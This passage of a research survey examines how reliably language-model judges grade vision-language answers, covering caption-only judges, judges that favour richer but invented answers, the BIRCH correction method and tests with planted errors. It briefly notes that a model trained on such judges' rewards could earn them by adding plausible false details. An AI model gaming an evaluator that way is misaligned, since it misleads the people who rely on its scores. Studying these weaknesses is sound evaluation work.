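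When GPT-5.5's two judgments differed, it found a mirage only with the caption in 162 cases and only with the image in 93, so the captions made it slightly harsher. Under the rule, an answer is usually not a mirage if it describes what the picture shows. A correct detail that the caption omits may look like an invention to a judge without the image, which would explain the difference. The effect on the results was small. The overall mirage rate was 32.2% with captions and 31.6% with images, and the four versions of the model ranked in the same order either way.

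The high agreement between GPT-5.5 with captions and GPT-5.5 with images does not show that their verdicts were right, because they share a model, a set of questions and a rule, and so can make the same mistakes. On 420 answers from a separate set, which two people labelled and a third adjudicated, GPT-5.5 with captions reached a kappa of only 0.63 with the human labels. With the sample weighted to match the full set, it found mirages in 39.0% of answers, while people found them in 24.6%. The human labels were also uncertain, since the two people reached a kappa of only 0.67 with each other before adjudication.

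Ahmed and colleagues also tested a judge that reads only the answer, with no question, caption or image. This judge, GPT-4o mini, agreed with people at a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.79 when it was given the question, the captions and the four yes-or-no questions. How strongly this supports using captions depends on how one counts garbled answers. If they count as mirages, the kappas are 0.65 without captions and 0.63 with them.

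In this test, a twelve-word caption was nearly as useful to the judge as the picture. The judge mostly needs to know what kind of picture the model received, and the captions include that. The test did not cover answers about the correct picture, where a judge would need to know much more.

### Comparing two captions with each other

For *Theia*, a collection of captioned disaster photographs, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) had two models from the Qwen3.5 family caption 100,000 photographs. They then had a third model from the family compare the two captions of each photograph, and deliberately withheld the image from it.

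They withhold the image from the judge for two reasons. A judge with the image would interpret the scene itself and compare the captions with that interpretation, but the aim is to measure how far the captions agree with each other. The captions are also meant for training a smaller model that will never have the original photographs. A judge without the image has the same limitation, so it can test whether the captions preserve the important information.

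The average agreement between the captions was 78.65 out of 100. This score measures how consistent the captions are and is weak evidence that they are accurate. The judge's prompt even includes an instruction not to decide which caption is right. For one photograph, the smaller model described a pleasure boat partly under water, and the larger one described the wreck of a military aircraft. Giano and colleagues, who could see the photograph, say that it shows a crashed plane. A judge with only the two captions can report that they conflict, but it would have reported excellent agreement if both models had described a boat.

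Giano and colleagues therefore also checked the captions against labels from people, who had already marked the photographs for 43 types of incident and damage. The judge decided whether each caption mentioned them. When the smaller model's caption mentioned an incident, people had also marked it 77.6% of the time, but its captions mentioned only 46.0% of the incidents that people had marked. The larger model's results were almost the same, at 77.2% and 46.9%.

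Two captions can receive a high similarity score even when both leave out the earthquake. The models mentioned earthquakes in only 3.7% and 4.7% of their captions for photographs that people had labelled as earthquakes. The omission is understandable, because a photograph of a collapsed building may not show why it collapsed.

The human labels also contain errors. Giano and colleagues found similar pictures of small contained fires with opposite labels, and bicycle accidents that the captions described correctly but the labels missed. Some apparent mistakes are therefore correct descriptions. The researchers had to look at the photographs to find these cases.

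### Tasks that suit a text-only judge

A judge needs the image much less when the right answer is already known. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) used such a judge in *VisionThink* to train a vision-language model by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on questions and is rewarded for good answers. The judge reads the question, the known answer and the model's answer, and returns 1 if the two answers match in meaning and 0 if they do not. Yang and colleagues found that text models made fewer errors in this role than vision-language models, and judging without the image also took less computation.

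One of their examples, a question about the percentage gap between two scenarios in a chart, shows the benefit of a language model over a simple program. The listed answer is 47. A standard marking program rejected "47%", because it converted the percentage to 0.47, but accepted 46, because it allowed an error of up to 5%. A language model can recognize without the chart that "47%" is correct and 46 is not.

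Yang and colleagues report no errors by the judge in a check of 1,000 cases. This result is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.3%, since at that rate a random sample of 1,000 would contain no errors about 5% of the time. The check also depends on the listed answers being right. If the chart showed 46 and the listed answer was a different number, the judge would reward the wrong answer every time.

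The judge's success also depends on the choice of questions. For a larger training run with 130,000 questions, Yang and colleagues removed those without a unique answer, such as requests to describe an image or write an essay.

*Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) provides a more recent check of the same kind of grading. It studies how models answer questions about an image when the accompanying text is true, false or irrelevant, and its judge compares each answer with the known visual fact. One of the researchers reviewed 719 verdicts with the image at hand and accepted 718, but could see each verdict before deciding, which makes it easier to agree. A second version of the judge, which was not told what kind of text the model had received, agreed with the main version on 90.2% of 1,799 answers. Agreement was lowest, at 85.7%, when the text was false. The verdict can therefore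 depend on what else the judge is told, even when the prompt includes the correct answer.

References also help with longer answers if they contain the facts at issue. *MINERVA* (2025) tested how well Gemini 2.0 Pro grades the reasoning behind models' answers about videos. A reference brought its scores closer to people's mainly for timing errors, perception errors and missing steps. The improvement was greatest for timing, where fluent reasoning can sound convincing even if it gets the order of events wrong.

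Text-only judges thus work best on short answers with a known solution. They can also catch errors that the description covers, such as naming the wrong kind of picture or, if the description records it, getting the order of two sounds wrong. They are a poor choice for judging open-ended descriptions or differences between similar images, unless someone has written down the relevant details. For any other task, researchers can run the judge again without the description. If its agreement with people barely changes, the first result is not evidence that it checked the answers against the description.

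## Whether reasoning in text can be separated from seeing

Liu and colleagues combined LLaVA with text-only GPT-4, which corrected some of LLaVA's mistakes on ScienceQA, a set of about 21,000 multiple-choice questions, some with an image. They first trained LLaVA on ScienceQA. On the 4,241 test questions, LLaVA wrote out its reasoning and then chose an option, while GPT-4 answered from the text alone. When the two disagreed, GPT-4 read the question again with both answers and their reasoning, and gave a final answer.

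Liu and colleagues also tried a simpler combination without a judge. They kept GPT-4's answer whenever it gave one, and used LLaVA's when GPT-4 replied that it lacked the necessary information.

| Accuracy on ScienceQA | All questions | With an image | With no image or accompanying text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 90.92% | 88.00% | 90.66% |
| Text-only GPT-4 | 82.69% | 70.75% | 90.73% |
| LLaVA fills GPT-4's gaps | 90.97% | 87.80% | 91.08% |
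| GPT-4 judges disagreements | 92.53% | 88.99% | 93.52% |

GPT-4 alone did far worse than LLaVA on questions with an image, but using it as a judge raised LLaVA's accuracy by about one point. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain to GPT-4's ability to recognize which of these questions do not require the image.

The simpler combination supports this explanation. It can differ from LLaVA only on questions that GPT-4 answered, yet it scored 87.80% on questions with an image, almost the same as LLaVA's 88.00%. So on the image questions that GPT-4 answered, it was right about as often without the picture as LLaVA was with it.

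### What the result can support

It is tempting to draw a broader conclusion, which takes four steps:

1. The judge did not see the image.
2. Accuracy on questions with an image rose when it judged.
3. The increase came from reasoning in text.
4. Part of answering questions about images is therefore separable from seeing them.

The first step is true of GPT-4 but not of the whole system, because LLaVA saw the image and GPT-4 read what LLaVA wrote. One question was whether a rocking chair is made of wood or silk. LLaVA reported wooden legs with a silk back and seat, and chose silk. GPT-4 noted that it had no image, rejected this report as implausible because silk is not stable or durable enough, and correctly chose wood. It had weighed LLaVA's report against general knowledge. If the chair had really been silk, the same reasoning would have led GPT-4 to reject a correct answer.

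Accuracy on questions with images rose by only 0.99 points. This is a net gain of at most 42 correct answers, even if every test question had an image. Liu and colleagues report a single result for each method, so we don't know how much the gain would vary if they repeated the experiment. GPT-4 helped more on questions with no image or accompanying text, where accuracy rose by 2.9 points.

The third step is the weakest, because LLaVA's written reasoning may have carried visual information to the judge. For example, if LLaVA writes that a thermometer shows 30 degrees and then picks the option for 20, GPT-4 can correct the mistake from the text, but only because LLaVA read the thermometer.

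Combining two models can also help by itself. They make different mistakes, so a disagreement marks a question as doubtful, and GPT-4 then gets a second attempt at it. The change in accuracy is

gain = d × (r − p)

where d is the share of questions on which the models disagree, r is the judge's accuracy on those questions and p is LLaVA's. If they disagreed on 20% of the questions with an image, a gain of one point would require the judge to be right only five points more often than LLaVA on that 20%. Filling GPT-4's gaps with LLaVA's answers barely helped, but this does not rule out a benefit from combining models, since that method never compares two answers.

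Liu and colleagues do not report two tests that would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In one, the judge would see which options the models chose but not their reasoning. In the other, it would choose between two attempts by GPT-4, both made without the image.

The conclusion itself is ambiguous, because "separable" could refer to any of these claims:

- A model can answer the question without the image.
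- A model can describe the image well enough without knowing the question.
- Perception and inference are separate processes inside a single model.

The ScienceQA result supports the claim about answering without the image, at least for some questions. The experiment did not test descriptions written in advance, because LLaVA already had the question when it wrote its reasoning. It also gives little evidence about how a single model works internally, since it divided the work between two models.

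### Answering without the image

How often a model can answer without the image depends heavily on the questions. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) took 540 images and their original questions from 21 public test sets, including ScienceQA. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions about each image. For three of them, it was also given text, such as the original question or simpler questions about what the picture shows. It wrote the fourth from the image alone. Because every set of questions uses the same images, any difference in results between the sets must come from the questions.

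All eleven models tested did worst on the questions written from the image alone. Phi-4 Multimodal, for example, fell from 49.8% on the original questions to 10.0% on these. The new questions may simply be harder, so the drop does not show that they require more looking. Human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers Gemini gave to its own questions, so the questions were hard even for Gemini.

Singla and colleagues withheld the images from six of the smaller open-weight models. Accuracy on the original questions fell from 40–69% to 5–9%, and accuracy on the four new sets was 1.5–9.4%. They conclude that the questions cannot be answered from their wording or from general knowledge.

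The conclusion may not extend to other models or formats. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so such low scores suggest that the models had to write the answers themselves or often declined to answer. ScienceQA lists the options, which gives a model without the image much more information. Because of the cost, Singla and colleagues did not run the larger proprietary models without images.

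Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did test such models and found nearly the opposite. They removed the images from six widely used tests of image and video understanding without telling the models. On average, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two versions of Gemini kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy. By the same measure, the six models in the study by Singla and colleagues kept only 10% to 15% of theirs on the original questions.

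Guessing can account for some of the accuracy that remains without images. On a four-option test, a model that scores 80% with images would score about 25% by choosing at random, which is 31% of its original score. The prompt also affects accuracy. GPT-5.1 did markedly worse when Asadi and colleagues told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

Researchers trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same test, it outscored all the leading vision-language models they tried and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned patterns in the questions that pointed to the right answers, and those patterns would not help with a real patient.

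A model can therefore answer without the image for different reasons, and accuracy alone does not distinguish them. GPT-4 can use the fact that rocking chairs are usually wooden outside ScienceQA, but a pattern in how one test's authors write their questions is useful only on that test.

### Describing the image without knowing the question

Someone who describes an image in advance has to guess which details a later question will need. *CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this reduces the accuracy of the answers. Vision-language models captioned 657 images without seeing any questions. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, then used the captions to answer about 50 multiple-choice questions per image. Yang and colleagues had first removed questions that Qwen could answer without a caption.

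The strongest proprietary models scored 9.2 to 16.4 points lower when Qwen answered from their captions than when they answered from the image themselves. For open-source models, the loss was 11 to 32.4 points, and it exceeded 40 on scenes meant for robots. Some of the loss may come from Qwen, because the comparison changes both the model that answers and its input. But Qwen answered from every model's captions, and models that scored almost the same from the image were up to 32 points apart through their captions. Evidently, a model can answer a question using details that it would leave out of a caption.

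*Momentum-Coupled Rubric Adaptation for Detailed Image Captioning* (2026) uses the same arrangement to compare captioning methods. It also keeps the answering model fixed, so differences in accuracy come from the captions.

Even detailed descriptions often omit a simple fact. For *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) had descriptions of photographs written without reference to the questions they would be used to answer, which were about the colour, material or state of an object. They then checked 500 descriptions against the questions and found that 110 lacked the required fact. They added a clause stating it to each of those, which they could do only because they now knew the question. The descriptions were detailed; one of a tennis player, for example, covers the lettering on his shirt, the grip and strings of his racket, and the netting behind him.

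Some images are hard to put into words. For *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) collected 1,391 visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests. To study perception and reasoning separately, they needed written descriptions that included everything relevant without giving away the rule behind the puzzle. They managed this for 209 puzzles, which all ask for the missing piece of a pattern, the odd one out or the next item in a sequence. They left out every puzzle about rotated figures or three-dimensional shapes, because a description would have lost too much information or might have revealed the required rotation.

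Tracing a path through a maze shows the difficulty of separating reasoning in text from seeing. *BabyVision* (2026) points out that people often solve mazes by drawing the path instead of explaining each step in words. The paper therefore includes a version of its visual test in which models answer by producing an image, such as the maze with the route marked.

A description such as "a square maze with an entrance at the top left" is accurate but useless for finding the route. A complete description would have to record every wall. A maze of 20 by 20 cells has 2 × 20 × 19 = 760 places where a wall could separate two neighbouring cells. If a model records each of them correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, the chance that the whole list is correct is

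0.999<sup>760</sup> ≈ 0.47

Many errors in the list would not affect the route, but one false gap in a wall can add a shortcut that the maze doesn't have. With a correct list, a text-only model or a simple search program could solve the maze without seeing it. In that sense, reasoning can be separated from seeing even in this task, but only with a description that nobody would write unless they expected the question.

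If the describing model is given the question, it can leave out most of the image. *Downscaling Intelligence* (2025) tells the describing model which details to attend to, and *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) shows it the question but forbids it to answer. In the second paper, the text-only reasoning model can also request missing details. These methods help when the answer depends on a few facts. If the question is how to get through a maze, the most useful short description is the list of turns from entrance to exit, and a model that can write this list has already solved the maze.

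### Perception and inference inside one model

Developers can separate seeing from reasoning by using two systems. In *Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (2026), vision programs detect what is in a scene, another program turns their output into text by fixed rules, and an ordinary text-only model answers from that text. A text-only judge that reads a description of an image works in much the same way. Such a system can work well whether or not a vision-language model has separate processes for seeing and reasoning.

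*Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) has a single model record visual details and reason about them in separate, alternating passages, which makes it possible to reward accurate perception during training. But this separates only the text the model writes, and the answer may depend on visual information that the text leaves out.

The puzzles in VRIQ provide evidence that this happens. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues asked five models to describe each of the 209 puzzles as if to someone who could not see it, and then to solve it in the same response. GPT-5.2 judged whether each description was correct by comparing it with one that people had checked. The counts below follow from the percentages they report:

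| Model | Solved after a correct description | Solved after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 (7B) | 13 of 25 (52%) | 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90 of 130 (69%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 175 of 193 (91%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 156 of 177 (88%) | 28 of 32 (88%) |

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues emphasize that even the best models failed on about 9% to 12% of the puzzles they had described correctly, so a good description is not enough. GPT-4o almost always failed after a faulty description, as one would expect if it reasoned from what it had written. More surprisingly, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved the puzzle about as often whether their description was correct or faulty.

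GPT-5.2 may have rejected some adequate descriptions, but this cannot explain the whole result. Human annotators disagreed with it on about 13 of Claude Opus 5's descriptions. Even if it had wrongly rejected all 13, 17 faulty descriptions would remain, and Claude Opus 5 solved at least 14 of the puzzles they described. Some of the faults may not have mattered to the solution, and in other cases the model may have used details that it left out or described wrongly. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a description is not a reliable record of what a model has perceived, and that some models may do part of the reasoning before they write the description.

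Three models also received the checked descriptions along with the images. LLaVA-1.6's accuracy on sequence puzzles rose by 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 28.4, while GPT-4o's rose by only 3.3. This suggests that the weaker models had trouble extracting the relevant details from the images. But they may also find text easier to reason about than an image, even when they see the details correctly.

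Lyu and colleagues compared reasoning from images and from text more directly. They tested ten open-weight vision-language models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They inserted a false sentence at the start of this reasoning, such as "The tennis player's shorts are blue" when the shorts in the photograph are black. They then let the model continue and recorded whether it still answered correctly. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly both without an inserted sentence and with a true one.

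On photographs, the models recovered from the false sentence only about half the time. With a neutral sentence in the same place, accuracy was 94%, so the interruption itself didn't cause the failures. Uncertainty about the picture wasn't the main cause either, since the models recovered only 47.5% of the time even when they had given the right answer a probability above 0.99 without the false sentence.

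Lyu and colleagues then replaced the image with written evidence and left everything else the same:

| Material | Recovery with the image | Recovery with text |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 50% | 86% |
| Charts | 69% | 79% |
| Mathematics problems | 78% | 87% |

For photographs, the text was the description discussed above, plus a clause stating the required fact if the description lacked it. These clauses made the text easier to use but do not explain the whole difference, because recovery was still 30.5 points higher with text than with the image on the 390 photographs whose descriptions needed no clause. For photographs and charts, one of the ten models, Qwen3.6-35B, instead recovered more often with the image.

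For most of the models, a fact they could read off the image did not correct a false sentence as well as the same fact in writing. These results count against the simple view that a model first converts an image into something like a description and then reasons from it as it would from text, because the two forms should then work about equally well.

The models do not seem to fail by ignoring the image. Lyu and colleagues measured attention, which is roughly how much weight a model gives each part of its input as it produces the next token. In nine of twelve combinations of model and material, they found no clear difference in attention to the image between answers that recovered and answers that did not. Doubling the weight on the image in two models changed recovery by less than five points. Attention does not show what information a model takes from the image or how it uses that information.

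Training on examples of checking the image worked better, raising recovery from 61.1% to 88.4% for InternVL3.5-8B and from 70.3% to 85.2% for MiMo-VL-7B. Similar training without false sentences reached only 69.6% and 58.8%, respectively. The models could evidently learn to use visual evidence they had previously failed to apply.

Singla and colleagues found a related result when they trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer their questions. They adjusted only the language layers and left the visual encoder unchanged, and accuracy rose by 17 to 27 points on their four sets of new questions. They caution that some of this gain may come from better formatting, but accuracy also rose on questions from other sources, from 40.9% to between 48.6% and 58.4%. The encoder's output must have contained visual information that the model had not been using well.

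The language layers have to interpret the encoder's output as well as reason about it, so training them could improve the model's perception, its reasoning or both. To show that perception and reasoning are separate processes, researchers would have to change what the model registers about the image, such as the colour of the tennis player's shorts, without changing how it reasons, and then do the reverse.

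## Judges that are given the image but hardly use it

A judge can recognize what a picture shows and still give a verdict that contradicts it. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) give the example of a photograph of a park bench and a question asking for the park's name. One answer correctly says that no name is visible. The other gives an invented name and claims that it is inscribed on the bench. The judge preferred the second answer. But when Zou and colleagues asked the same model the question directly, it replied that the picture does not show the park's name.

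The model could evidently see that there was no inscription, but it did not use this when comparing the two answers. To find out how common this is, Zou and colleagues measured how much judges gain from having the image.

### How much the image adds

They define image reliance as

image reliance = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

where accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people preferred. They used two collections of pairs. One comes from MLLM-as-a-Judge, for which Chen and colleagues had already tested judges without images in 2024. The other is VL-RewardBench, a set of 1,247 pairs selected because several smaller models made mistakes on them. GPT-4o chose the preferred answer in 66.45% of the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs with the image and in 65.46% without it. On VL-RewardBench, the figures were 61.12% and 57.92%. The image reliance of all six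 judges, in percentage points, was:

| Judge | MLLM-as-a-Judge | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 3.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.98 | 2.54 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 2.82 | 4.02 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 2.89 | 2.13 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | −1.01 | 2.52 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | −0.13 | 1.88 |

No judge gained more than about four points from the image, and two of them did slightly better without it on MLLM-as-a-Judge.

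Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are nearly blind to images, but image reliance measures only the image's net effect on accuracy. Suppose removing the image changes 20 of 100 verdicts, 11 from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. Image reliance is then only two points, although the image affected a fifth of the verdicts. A low value shows that the image does little to make the judge more accurate, but the judge may still have given different verdicts without it.

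### A preference for the richer answer

Zou and colleagues suspected that judges were choosing the more informative answer. They define informativeness as how much explanation, context, examples or other material an answer adds to a minimal reply, whether or not the additions are true. They had GPT-4o pick the more informative answer in each pair without seeing the image, and told it to disregard correctness. On 100 pairs from each collection, its choices matched those of human annotators 91% and 94% of the time.

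They then split the pairs into those where people preferred the more informative answer and those where they preferred the other one. The difference in the judge's accuracy is what they call informativeness bias:

informativeness bias = accuracy where the richer answer is better − accuracy where it is worse

On MLLM-as-a-Judge, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, a bias of 59.0 points. Random guessing would get 50% in both groups, so GPT-4o did much worse than chance in the second, where the richer answer was wrong. The bias was 40.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 29.5 for Phi-4-multimodal, a small open model.

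The overall accuracy hides this because the richer answer is worse in only 32% of the pairs. For GPT-4o, the two groups combine to

0.68 × 85.3% + 0.32 × 26.3% ≈ 66.4%

If the groups were the same size, the judges' accuracy would be (85.3% + 26.3%) / 2 = 55.8%. Zou and colleagues confirmed this by dropping pairs until the groups were balanced, which lowered accuracy to around 55%.

They regard the balanced figure as a better measure of real performance, but whether it is depends on how people use the judge. If the richer answer is usually better in the pairs a judge compares, 66% is the relevant number. The balanced figure matters more when the judge's verdicts are used as rewards to train another model, because that model can earn rewards by adding plausible details, which may make cases where the richer answer is wrong more common.

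Mistakes in the human labels can also inflate the measured bias. Suppose the richer answer is truly better in 70 of 100 pairs, and annotators mislabel one pair in ten. The group where the richer answer is labelled worse then contains 27 correctly labelled pairs and 7 mislabelled ones. A perfect judge would appear to be right on only 27 of the 34 pairs in this group (79%), but on 63 of the 66 in the other (95%), an apparent bias of 16 points.

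Zou and colleagues therefore corrected the labels by hand before their analysis. One label in VL-RewardBench had ranked an answer that gave the number of flags in a picture as 27 above one that said there were too many to count, although the picture clearly shows more than 27. People can evidently be drawn to a specific but wrong answer too. Some labelling errors probably remain, but they are unlikely to explain a bias of 59 points.

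The judges did make some use of the image. Their informativeness bias was up to 18.6 points higher without it, and they relied on it more for pairs in which the richer answer was worse. Those pairs require the judge to find a mistake, which it often can't do without the image.

More informative answers also tend to be longer, so Zou and colleagues tested whether length alone could account for the bias. They had GPT-4o lengthen the shorter answer in each pair through repetition or padding, without adding information, and kept only the pairs whose answers then differed by no more than five words. The bias on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points for GPT-4o and from 40.6 to 33.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

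Length therefore explains some but not most of the bias. The remaining figures may be slightly too high, because the padded answer was usually the less informative one. If a judge penalizes repetition, padding makes it more likely to choose the more informative answer.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

If a model can answer a question about an image correctly but ignores what it sees when it judges, one possible remedy is to make it write down what it sees first. Zou and colleagues tried two simple versions, in which the judge either captioned the image before comparing the answers or answered the question itself and used its answer as a reference. Neither helped GPT-4o, whose accuracy on MLLM-as-a-Judge fell from 66.45% to 65.79% with a caption and to 65.14% with its own answer.

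The captions often left out the detail in dispute. The caption for the park bench did not mention whether a name was visible, so the judge again accepted the invented name. The judge's own answer was more useful for catching false details. With it, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 31.8% where the richer answer was worse. But accuracy fell from 85.3% to 80.7% where the richer answer was better, because GPT-4o now rejected correct details that its own answer lacked. In one case, it marked down an answer for correctly stating the position of a "No Stop" sign.

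Their main method, BIRCH, avoids this by using the candidates' answers to decide what to check:

1. The judge compares each answer with the image and rewrites it. It corrects mistakes and removes unsupported claims, with an explanation. For example, "Boeing 747" becomes "a commercial airliner", with a note that the picture does not confirm the exact model.
2. The judge merges the two corrected answers into a single text, which Zou and colleagues call the anchor.
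3. The judge compares the original answers with the anchor and chooses the better one.

The anchor should therefore cover every detail in either answer, whether the judge confirmed, corrected or removed it. The judge does the first two steps in one pass, so it runs twice instead of once. For one model, this raised the time per pair from 3.9 to 7.5 seconds.

BIRCH improved all eight judges on both collections, by 2.6 to 9.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 66.45% to 75.78% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.12% to 66.95% on VL-RewardBench. Weaker vision models such as LLaVA-1.5-13B gained less, presumably because they are worse at correcting the answers.

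Most of the gain came from the pairs where the richer answer was worse. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on these pairs and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the others. But 45.3% is below chance, so GPT-4o still picked the wrong answer in most of the pairs the method was designed for.

Some of the remaining errors occur while the judge writes the anchor. In one example, an answer gave a figure of 5.2 million instead of 5,200 million, and the judge copied the mistake into the anchor. In another example, the anchor was accurate, but the judge still chose a detailed answer that never said what filled a balloon over a shorter one that correctly said it was a light gas.

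### Editing the image instead of removing it

Removing an image is a crude test of whether a judge uses it. It is more precise to change one relevant detail and check whether the verdict changes accordingly. Khanbayov and Kurban ran such a test in *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* and found that its results are easy to misread.

Suppose that a written line of reasoning about a chart includes the false claim that the tallest bar is blue. The researchers edit the chart so that the tallest bar really is blue, and leave the text unchanged. A judge that checks the claim against the chart should now change its verdict. They also show the judge a re-encoded copy of the original chart with the same content, because some verdicts may change for no good reason. The score is

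edit score = share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after re-encoding

A judge scores 1 if it always follows the edit and is otherwise stable, and 0 if it ignores images. It also scores 0 if it looks at the chart but misses the edit, for example because it reads the original colour correctly and misreads the new one. A low edit score therefore cannot show by itself that a judge ignores images.

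Khanbayov and Kurban propose a second check to separate these cases. The judge sees the original image with two versions of the reasoning, one correct and one with a false visual detail, and scores each. The detection rate is how often it scores the correct version higher. The false detail should be as plausible as the true one to someone who reads only the text, so a judge that ignored the image would succeed at most half the time. If the detection rate is clearly above half, the judge must be using some information from the image, whatever its edit score.

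They tested nine judges on four sets of questions, two of which had only 16 and 22 items. On the two larger sets, every judge's detection rate was higher than its edit score, by 0.32 on average. The contrast between two of the judges shows why both numbers are needed:

| Judge | Questions | Detection rate | Edit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | ScienceQA | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | Average of all four sets | 0.48 | −0.01 |
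| Gemini 3.5 Flash | ScienceQA | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Average of all four sets | 0.87 | 0.70 |

The ScienceQA questions show a map of the United States with one state highlighted and ask for its capital. The edit highlights a different state. Llama-3.2-Vision detected the false capital in all 22 cases, although it seems to ignore the map if judged by its edit score alone. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, because the highest detection rate of any open-weight judge on these questions without the map was 0.64, and at that rate the chance of 22 successes in a row is about 1 in 18,000.

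Llama-3.2-Vision also detected the edit. Its average score fell from 8.2 to 6.5, but its scores rarely crossed the threshold that the researchers used to turn a score into a verdict, which made the edit score misleading. The same problem may account for part of the gap elsewhere, since the detection rate can register a small difference between two scores that the edit score may miss.

Llama-3.2-Vision's average detection rate of 0.48 is no better than chance, and it returned the same score every time on the set with 16 questions, so the one result that makes it look like a good judge is misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest of the nine judges, had the highest average on both measures. But on HallusionBench, a set of questions about misleading images, it detected 94% of the false details and had an edit score of only 0.55.

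Khanbayov and Kurban also object to comparing a judge's verdicts with and without an image, because a judge may react to a missing image without using the content of one that is present. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed 90% of its verdicts when they replaced the image with a blank one, but only 33% when they used an image from another question. This is a reason not to treat image reliance as a measure of how carefully a judge looks at the image.

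The objection does not apply to informativeness bias, which Zou and colleagues measured with the image present. The detection rates support part of their account, because several judges could identify a false detail in one test but did not act on the same kind of detail in another.

### Planted errors that judges miss

The judges that Zou and colleagues tested are now old, so it matters whether stronger models make similar mistakes. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5 by planting errors in good answers.

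Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 600 questions about images and then made altered copies of its answers, each meant to contain a particular kind of error. A dalmatian might become a labrador, or a rise of 15% might become one of 12%. People reviewed the copies and separated real errors from harmless changes, such as paraphrases.

The share of errors that the judges missed depended strongly on the format. The ranges below cover the four judges:

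| Format | What counts as a miss | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, simple prompt | The score does not change | 32–44% |
| Score one answer on separate criteria | No relevant score changes | 25–33% |
| Score one answer with a reference answer | The altered answer gets full marks | 15–22% |
| Choose between two answers, simple prompt | The judge does not choose the good answer | 13–23% |
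| Choose between two answers on separate criteria | The judge does not choose the good answer | 12–16% |

Khan and colleagues recommend having the judge choose between two answers on separate criteria. But the percentages are not strictly comparable, because what counts as a miss differs between formats. A judge that chose between two answers at random would miss half of the errors. When a judge scores one answer at a time, any random change in the score can look like a detection.

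The harmless changes suggest that this happened often. With the simple prompt, scores changed for 56–68% of answers with real errors, but also for 50–57% of answers with harmless changes. Much of the apparent detection may therefore be noise, and the judges may have missed more errors than the table shows.

Asking a judge to choose between two answers works well for finding the worse one, but the judge will usually name a winner even if there is no real difference. When two answers differed only by a harmless change, the judges treated them as equal in just 12–23% of cases.

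The result with a reference answer also makes the judge look somewhat better than it is, because the reference was the original good answer and the judge could find the error by comparing two nearly identical texts. When Khan and colleagues used a differently worded reference, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 18.8% of the errors, up from 15.1%.

Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the fewest errors when choosing between two answers, but it had also written both answers, which may have made the errors easier for it to spot. Giving the judges more time to reason improved their scoring of single answers about images but generally made their choices between two answers worse.

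The judge may fail to see these errors, or it may see them and ignore them, as with the park bench. To find out which, Khan and colleagues checked whether Gemini 3.1 Pro's written explanations mentioned the planted errors. It sometimes mentioned an error without lowering the score, especially when it scored one answer at a time. But counting these cases as detections improved the results only slightly, because for most of the errors it missed, its explanation gave no sign that it had noticed them. Getting a judge to score in line with its own explanation would therefore fix only a small part of the problem.

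### Multimodal RewardBench 2

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) compares image-aware judges more broadly. It contains 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks. Three of these are creating images, editing them, and producing a mixture of text and images. Only the fourth, multimodal reasoning, involves answering questions about images. In each pair for this task, the better response has the right answer and reasoning that all three annotators accepted. The worse one has either a wrong answer or a right answer reached through faulty reasoning.

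| Judge | Multimodal reasoning | Average of the four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 76.3% |

GPT-4o, which many evaluations have used as a judge, did barely better than chance on multimodal reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro did far better but still fell short of human performance, which Hu and colleagues put at more than 90%.

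The way the pairs were selected makes this gap larger than it would be on ordinary pairs. Hu and colleagues removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly, which raises the human figure. For the three tasks that involve creating or editing images, they also removed pairs on which nine model judges almost all gave the same verdict. These were mostly easy cases, so removing them lowers the judges' accuracy.

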